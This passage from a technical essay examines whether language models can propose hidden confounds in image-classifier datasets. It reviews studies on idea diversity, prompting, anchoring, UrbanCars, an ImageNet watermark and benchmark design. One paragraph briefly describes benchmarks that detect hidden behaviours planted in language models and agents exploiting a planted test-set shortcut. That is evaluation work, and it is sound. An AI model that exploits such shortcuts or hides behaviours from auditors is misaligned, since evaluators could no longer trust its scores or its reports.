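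The gap arose because different people started with different ideas, while separate model sessions tended to start with similar ones. The first ideas from ten people covered an average of 14.3 categories, compared with 8.7 for ten sessions of GPT-4o and 4.2 for ten sessions of the newer gpt-5.6-sol. The minimum possible is three. Within a list of ten ideas, each new idea added about one new category on average for both people and GPT-4o, so one GPT-4o session was about as wide-ranging as one person.

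A model's list may therefore be at least as broad as a lone designer's. The risk of a narrow list is greater when someone replaces a varied team with a model, or runs the same prompt ten times and treats the results as ten independent opinions.

Unlike confounds, product ideas have no correct set. If the ruler is the first suggestion in all ten sessions, and the classifier does rely on it, the agreement does no harm. The most relevant measure in Terwiesch and colleagues' study is the distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea. As the number of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea that was hardest to match, it fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. A longer list of confounds might likewise include more of those that people would name but still miss some.

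Models may show more variety when they work with data than when they write a list. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents based on four models tested a given hypothesis on the same dataset and could choose which variables to adjust for. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that the agents' estimates and conclusions varied about as much as in studies with many human analysts, and that changing the model or its persona shifted them. About a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the analyses didn't fit a list of analytical choices written in advance. Agents can therefore make choices that such a list leaves out, but this doesn't show that they find confounds that people miss.

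### Which proxies a model should catch

The main reasons to use a model are its breadth and its ability to work through the same questions for a thousand classes, which a person would find tedious. These advantages should help with some kinds of proxy much more than others. The table gives predictions based on the evidence so far, not measured results.

| Kind of proxy | Example | Would a model list it? |
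|---|---|---|
| Common and documented | A ruler beside a skin lesion | Probably |
| Documented in another field | Portable X-ray machines for the sickest patients | Probably, if asked how people collected the data |
| Too constant to mention | The absence of a pandemic | Probably not, unless asked what never changes |
| Local to one dataset | A photographer's signature on one class | Not without seeing the data |
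| Hard to put into words | A faint texture left by an image generator | Perhaps the general type, but not the pattern |
| Produced by the pipeline | Real images saved as WebP and synthetic ones as JPEG | Only if told how the files were made |

A stronger model may not help much with a signature or a file format, because its training text doesn't contain the missing information. Showing the model sample images and the scripts that processed them would help more. Even then, a fine texture might have no name, and the model might not perceive it.

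### Getting more out of a model

A different request may draw out a confound that a model has learned about but leaves out of its answer. Language models are trained partly on people's ratings of their answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that raters tend to prefer familiar text, which makes models more likely to give typical answers. *Verbalized sampling* is meant to counter this by asking the model for several answers and a probability for each. A designer could ask for 50 possible confounds with their probabilities and look most closely at the ones with low probabilities.

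The probabilities may matter less than the length of the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the valid answers to simple questions a model gave. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Maximum number of answers | Asked for all answers | Asked for all answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 48.2% | 46.6% |
| 50 | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 92.8% | 87.2% |
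| 1,000 | 94.1% | 92.2% |

Simply asking for everything worked slightly better here, though asking for probabilities had a slight advantage with a smaller Llama model. Most of the gain came within the first 50 answers, but these questions had known sets of valid answers, and a list of confounds could need to be much longer.

A model is also unreliable at picking at random from its own list. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example of a model that produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. The designer can use an ordinary random-number generator to choose instead, or test every item.

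Rewording a prompt has less effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid clichés or to take a different approach from most language models, the share of classifiable answers that gave the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, an increase that could have been due to chance.

Personas are meant to separate knowledge that is divided among people but blended together in a model. Deng and colleagues gave each session a randomly chosen identity, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. This raised the number of combinations from 89 to 208, the same as for people. Using famous fitness entrepreneurs as personas produced only 164, perhaps because the model associates them with similar ideas.

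With random personas, each session stayed closer to its starting point. To counter this, the researchers had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then expand them. They also gave people a similar procedure. The table shows how many combinations 83 participants or sessions covered.

| Source of ideas | Combinations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 |
| GPT-4o with revision | 152 |
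| People with revision | 184 |
| People | 196 |
| GPT-4o with random personas and revision | 240 |

So the model could exceed the human range, at least for fitness products, but the result may depend on the task. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), groups of people simulated by language models produced less varied metaphors than every group of real people. Making the models' output more random narrowed the gap but also made the text less fluent.

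To find confounds, it would make sense to choose personas who see different parts of the process. A nurse, a camera technician and the clerk who enters the labels might each notice something different. But a simulated clerk can only repeat or combine what the model has learned about clerks, so it could miss something a real clerk may know, such as that the clinic changed its camera in March.

### Pooling lists from different models

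A designer can look for variety by using models from several companies, but those models may still make similar mistakes. In *Hidden Clones*, errors correlated at 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the effect of mixing families varied between datasets. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from separate families, Gemma and Qwen. The study found larger gains when the second stage of checking made different mistakes from the judge it replaced, regardless of model family. A designer could therefore compare the lists that models propose for an old dataset with known proxies, and choose the models whose lists overlap least.

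How the designer combines the lists also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%.

A designer needs the kind of suggestion that only one model makes, which a vote discards but pooling the lists keeps. However, pooling can produce a figure as high as 98.4% by chance. If each question had four options, 15 random guessers would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. Pooling is useful only if the designer has the resources to test the false suggestions along with the true ones.

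### When the designer reads the model's list first

A model's list can also change what the designer thinks of. *Anchoring* occurs when an early suggestion pulls later thinking towards it, and design researchers call a similar effect *design fixation*. A designer who reads a sensible list of 30 confounds may then produce variations on those 30, or decide that the list is complete.

Design experiments give some reason for concern. Deng and colleagues review studies in which product developers who saw existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas. In another study, people borrowed from examples even after researchers told them not to. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reviews design contests and reports that letting entrants see the leading submissions raises average quality but lowers originality, while hiding the submissions has the opposite effects.

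The evidence on AI suggestions is less consistent. *Inkspire* (2025) reports contradictory experimental results on whether generative AI makes fixation worse. In one experiment, people who used ChatGPT to think of ways to protect a falling egg had more ideas but remained fixated on particular solutions. These experiments concern products and drawings, so they don't show how much a list of confounds would narrow a designer's search.

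Even a moderate effect could matter. In the earlier example, a designer and a model with independent misses together named 91% of the proxies. If reading the model's list first halved the designer's chance of naming a proxy that the model had missed, the total would fall to 80.5%, even though the designer would know no less and the model's list would be the same. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses would cause the same drop.

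The simplest remedy is for the designer and the model each to write a list before seeing the other's. Models, like designers, may be influenced by what they are shown. In Terwiesch and colleagues' study, GPT-4's ideas were slightly less diverse when the prompt included examples, and the AURA paper suggests that expert reward functions may have biased its model. Separate lists may contain more poor suggestions, as happens in contests where entrants can't see each other's submissions, but later tests on the data can remove many of them.

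After that, the designer can show the model both lists and ask for features unlike any on either list. Deng and colleagues' revision experiment suggests a model is better suited to this step than a person. Instructions to make the ideas more distinct raised GPT-4o's rate of finding new categories from 1.02 to 1.35 per idea, while people's rate hardly changed.

Separate lists from the designer and the model can't help with a proxy that neither would name. Variation that needs no description, such as AutoBackSwap's random backgrounds, would work better there, although changing the background would not remove a signature written across the bird itself.

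## Testing whether proposals find confounds nobody named

A good score on Waterbirds can't show that a proposer would find a confound nobody has named, because the dataset's confound, the background, has been public since 2019. Anyone who writes prompts for the dataset knows what to vary, as Yadav and colleagues did. A language model's training data probably mentions the confound too, and the class names alone could lead the model to propose it, since few other datasets divide birds into waterbirds and landbirds.

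Familiarity of this kind can inflate scores. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which language models did better on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent unpublished problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the benchmark's examples.

Researchers keep using known confounds because they need known answers to check results against. Ravuru and Srivastava chose to test BERT and RoBERTa because an earlier paper had already established which patterns each one exploits. But such a test can confirm only that a model avoids shortcuts people already know about.

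### Naming a confound and removing it

Accuracy after training depends on both naming the right feature and varying it well. Alavi tested naming and varying separately, on a version of Waterbirds with two confounds, the background and a semi-transparent watermark. One version of PEEL compares images the classifier gets wrong with images it gets confidently right, and uses language models to turn the differences into suspected confounds. This version identified both the background and the watermark.

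| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% |
| Edits picked at random from a library | 76.3% |
| PEEL's suspected confounds, generated edits | 78.9% |
| PEEL's suspected confounds, exact edits | 98.0% |
| Confounds listed by hand, exact edits | 98.2% |

Most of the difference between 78.9% and 98.0% seems to come from the editing. Across three datasets, only 14–43% of the generated edits that passed the checks changed the type of background. A proposer can therefore name the right confound and still get a mediocre score.

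The 98.0% isn't strong evidence of discovery either, because a language model matched each suspicion to one of a few existing edits for these benchmarks, such as swapping the background or removing the watermark. Alavi acknowledges that this tests selection, not the discovery of new interventions.

PEEL tests a suspected confound by editing the feature and measuring how much the classifier's confidence changes, but any large edit can change that confidence. Ten of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one land background with another, passed the test Alavi had specified in advance. None passed once Alavi compared each edit with placebos of the same kind, but Alavi made this correction after seeing the first results.

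### When fixing one shortcut exposes another

Waterbirds has one planted confound, but real data usually have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each picture shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the classifier must tell city cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as trucks). In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object, which might be a fire hydrant or a cow. Both are mismatched in only 0.25% of the training images.

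The researchers trained classifiers with GroupDRO, using labels for one confound, the other, or both. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when each confound was misleading, compared with accuracy on images like those in training.

| Confounds labelled | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
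| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others. In their experiments, labelling only the background more than doubled the harm from misleading objects, and labelling only the object doubled the harm from misleading backgrounds. A designer with an incomplete list of confounds could cause the same problem.

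However, accuracy when both cues were misleading improved whichever cue they labelled. As in the earlier example from Alavi's linear model, both results can occur without any increase in reliance, because a classifier that stops using the background can no longer use it to correct for a misleading object. The bird photograph results fit this explanation. Varying only the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. New errors after a fix could even help reveal a missing confound, provided the data contain some exceptions to it.

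Li and colleagues also developed a remedy that trains a separate final layer for each type of variation and combines the layers' outputs. It reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but someone has to specify which types of shortcut to expect. *MiMu* (2025) presents a later method for reducing several shortcuts at once, but leaves unknown ones as an open problem.

### A watermark in ImageNet

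Li and colleagues also found a confound that nobody had planted, in a dataset that researchers had used for about a decade. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact there. None of the validation photographs of cartons do. A ResNet-50 recognized only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% accuracy across all 1,000 classes.

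The researchers then put a watermark with different Chinese text on every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the tested models, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points even for versions of CLIP that had never trained on ImageNet's labels. The web images used to train some of these versions also include watermarked cartons.

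When the researchers varied texture or background in training, the watermark's effect on carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points. They count this as another case of amplification, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference amounts to only three images. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence of amplification.

A language model given only the word "carton" probably wouldn't have guessed the watermark, though one that saw the training images might have noticed it. Asking a model today can't settle this, because the paper has been public since December 2022 and may be in the model's training data.

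### Hindsight in chest X-rays

Medical imaging has the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes classifiers that lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a different collection, probably because they relied on features specific to the source. Li and colleagues mention COVID classifiers that did much worse once researchers removed cues such as hospital tags.

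Specialists failed to predict where such confounds would occur. The COVID researchers had expected fewer in a dataset from a single region, but classifiers trained on such a dataset also did badly on outside images. There had been warnings before the pandemic. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested how well pneumonia classifiers transferred between hospitals, using 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) suggested that classifiers could be using differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning.

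A language model asked today for confounds in chest X-rays will probably list hospital tags, the X-ray machine and the patient's position. But it may be repeating what researchers have already found, so the list doesn't show that the model could have identified these confounds before they did.

Researchers could test whether a model proposes a confound that was discovered after its training text ended, but such models are old, and their failures would be weak evidence about current ones. Researchers could also ask current models to propose confounds in datasets now in use, seal the answers, and compare them with whatever people discover over the next few years.

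### A test with hidden confounds

Planting new confounds would give an answer sooner. The test could have six steps:

1. Collect new data and plant several kinds of confound, such as objects, camera settings, habits of the people who label the data, and traces of file processing. Spread them over many datasets, with a few in each.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each dataset and confirm that it relies on the planted confounds.
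3. Give people and language models the same task description, sample data and processing scripts, but not the answers. Collect their lists separately, with the same maximum length.
4. Use the same software to make an exact edit for every feature that anyone names, so that the test measures naming and not editing.
5. Train new classifiers on the variations from the human list, from the model's list, from both together and from a random selection. Keep the number of images, the number of varied factors and the amount of training equal wherever possible.
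6. Reverse each confound in the test data, separately and together, and measure accuracy.

The random selection matters because variety can help even when nobody has chosen it well. In Alavi's bird experiment, random edits achieved about a third of the gain from the right edits. In an experiment with text classifiers, selecting kinds of rewriting worked no better than using all 12 available. Training on all 12 gave 64.7% accuracy on a test designed to expose shortcuts, compared with 62.8% for the kinds PEEL selected from the classifier's mistakes and 59.0% for ordinary training.

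The combined list from a person and a model will usually be longer than either list alone, so it needs its own control. Researchers could compare it with a combined list from two people and another from two models. If the person and model together do better than two people, the model has added something that a second person would not.

Changing confounds one at a time can make a classifier look safer than it is. When Alavi planted eight confounds in the same images, randomizing one rarely changed the classifier's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A check that counted changed answers found none of the eight in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in confidence found all of them.

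If the people who plant the confounds use only those they can think of, the test will favour proposers who think like them. Using a language model to choose the confounds would favour similar models. Drawing some at random from every setting in an image-processing program would reduce this bias but not remove it, because the people who wrote the program chose its settings.

### Benchmarks that come close

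*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, which hides 351 mechanisms in 15 synthetic tables. Each table has 1 million to 10 million rows, and its columns are based on real data from areas such as health and finance. A system receives a table and an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, and must work out what affects that outcome and under what conditions. The evaluator tests each proposal by changing the relevant variables in the hidden simulation.

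| Method | Share of proposals that were correct | Share of hidden mechanisms found |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for correlations | 0% | 1% |
| Language model that cannot run code | 18% | 33% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 39% |
| Statistical model that ranks columns for a language model | 20% | 40% |
| HypAgent | 47% | 51% |

HypAgent, the study's own system, removes the effects it has already explained before it looks for more. Without this step, the share of mechanisms it found fell by 12 points, and it proposed many more duplicates. A system that proposes confounds might benefit from the same approach, since a strong confound can hide weaker ones.

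HypAgent missed 172 mechanisms. For 53 of them it failed to identify a relevant variable, and for the rest it misjudged the form or size of the effect. It therefore found a relevant variable for about 85% of all the mechanisms. This may be the more useful figure here, because a designer can vary a factor without knowing exactly how it affects the outcome.

But HypAgent chose among 53 to 65 columns that already had names, so OpenHypBench doesn't test whether a system can name a factor that nobody recorded. It also rewards finding causes, whereas proxies are more like the benchmark's decoys, columns that correlate with a cause but don't affect the outcome. Asking systems to list the decoys would be closer to finding confounds.

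The study also used related models. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the mechanisms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for them, and Opus made the final decision on whether a proposal matched. This is less circular than OMNI-EPIC's measure of progress, because the simulation tests the proposals independently. But related models may come up with similar mechanisms, and the study had no human participants for comparison.

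In *TRoVe*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2025) looked for planted shortcuts in images without asking a language model to list candidates. They trained 101 models to classify the direction a blue circle was moving in a sequence of pictures. In the training data, a red background, a red rectangle or a red circle usually appeared when the blue circle moved south. TRoVe groups similar frames, then ranks the groups by how much accuracy falls when a frame from the group is present and by how confidently the model gives the same wrong answer from that frame alone.

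The planted feature appeared in all of the 100 highest-ranked images for the red background, 97.8% for the rectangle and 99.3% for the circle. These shortcuts would be obvious to anyone who saw the data, but TRoVe also found some that nobody had planted. One existing video model was 15.4 points less accurate at recognizing people sticking out their tongues when a baby was in the picture. A person still has to look at each group and work out what its images share. TRoVe also depends on the model's errors, so it can't find a proxy that has no exceptions in the validation data.

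*ConceptScope* (2025) extracts recurring visual concepts from CLIP's internal representations, and reports finding previously unrecognized biases in ImageNet this way. The method can find only concepts that CLIP represents. Still, researchers could use audits like this to test proposals without having to think of confounds to plant. They could audit a new dataset and keep the results private until people and models had submitted their lists of suspected confounds.

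Two benchmarks for AI agents use related designs. *AuditBench* (2026) tests whether an investigating agent can find hidden behaviours in 56 language models. The most useful tools had other models write varied prompts for the model under investigation. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants a shortcut in a public test set and removes it from a held-out one, so a gap between the two scores shows that an agent exploited the shortcut. A hidden-confound test could measure reliance on the confound in the same way. Neither benchmark requires agents to list features to vary before training.

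### Estimating what both lists missed

Outside a planted test, nobody knows how many confounds a dataset has, but the overlap between two separate lists can give a rough estimate. Ecologists use *capture-recapture* to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. The following example applies this method to confounds, using invented numbers.

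Suppose people name 20 confounds that later tests confirm, a language model names 30, and 15 are on both lists. The model found 15 of the people's 20, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the confounds, its 30 are three-quarters of a total of 40. As a formula, with *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> for the lengths of the lists and *m* for the number shared,

*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m* = (20 × 30)/15 = 40.

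| | Model named it | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| People named it | 15 | 5 |
| People missed it | 15 | 5 (estimated) |

The two lists contain 35 different confounds, so about 5 remain unseen. Because the numbers are small, this estimate has a standard error of about 4, so the total could easily be 36 or 44.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two lists are independent. If people and the model tend to miss the same confounds, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the dataset also has 20 confounds that neither people nor the model could name. The lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 60, with 25 on neither list.

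The error can be large even when both lists are long. In the earlier example, a designer and a model each missed 30% of the proxies, and their misses were correlated at 0.6. With 100 proxies, each would name 70, and about 62 would be on both lists. The formula would estimate that only about one proxy was on neither list, when the true number was nearly 22. A large overlap can mean that the lists are almost complete or that they tend to miss the same proxies.

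A designer can test how much this matters by assuming a link between the lists. If the model's odds of naming a confound are three times as high when people also name it as when they miss it, the estimated number of confounds on neither list triples from 5 to 15, and the estimated total rises to 50. Letting people read the model's list first would strengthen the link and make the simple estimate even less reliable.

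Careless matching causes the opposite error. If a scorer missed three matches, for example by treating "shadows" and "direction of light" as different, the overlap would fall from 15 to 12 and the estimate would rise to 50.

A better check would use a third list from a method that doesn't depend on words, such as TRoVe's grouping of similar images. Suppose that method found 12 confounds, and only 6 were among the 35 that people and the model had named. The same formula would then give an estimate of 70 confounds in total, which would suggest that people and the model had missed half of them.
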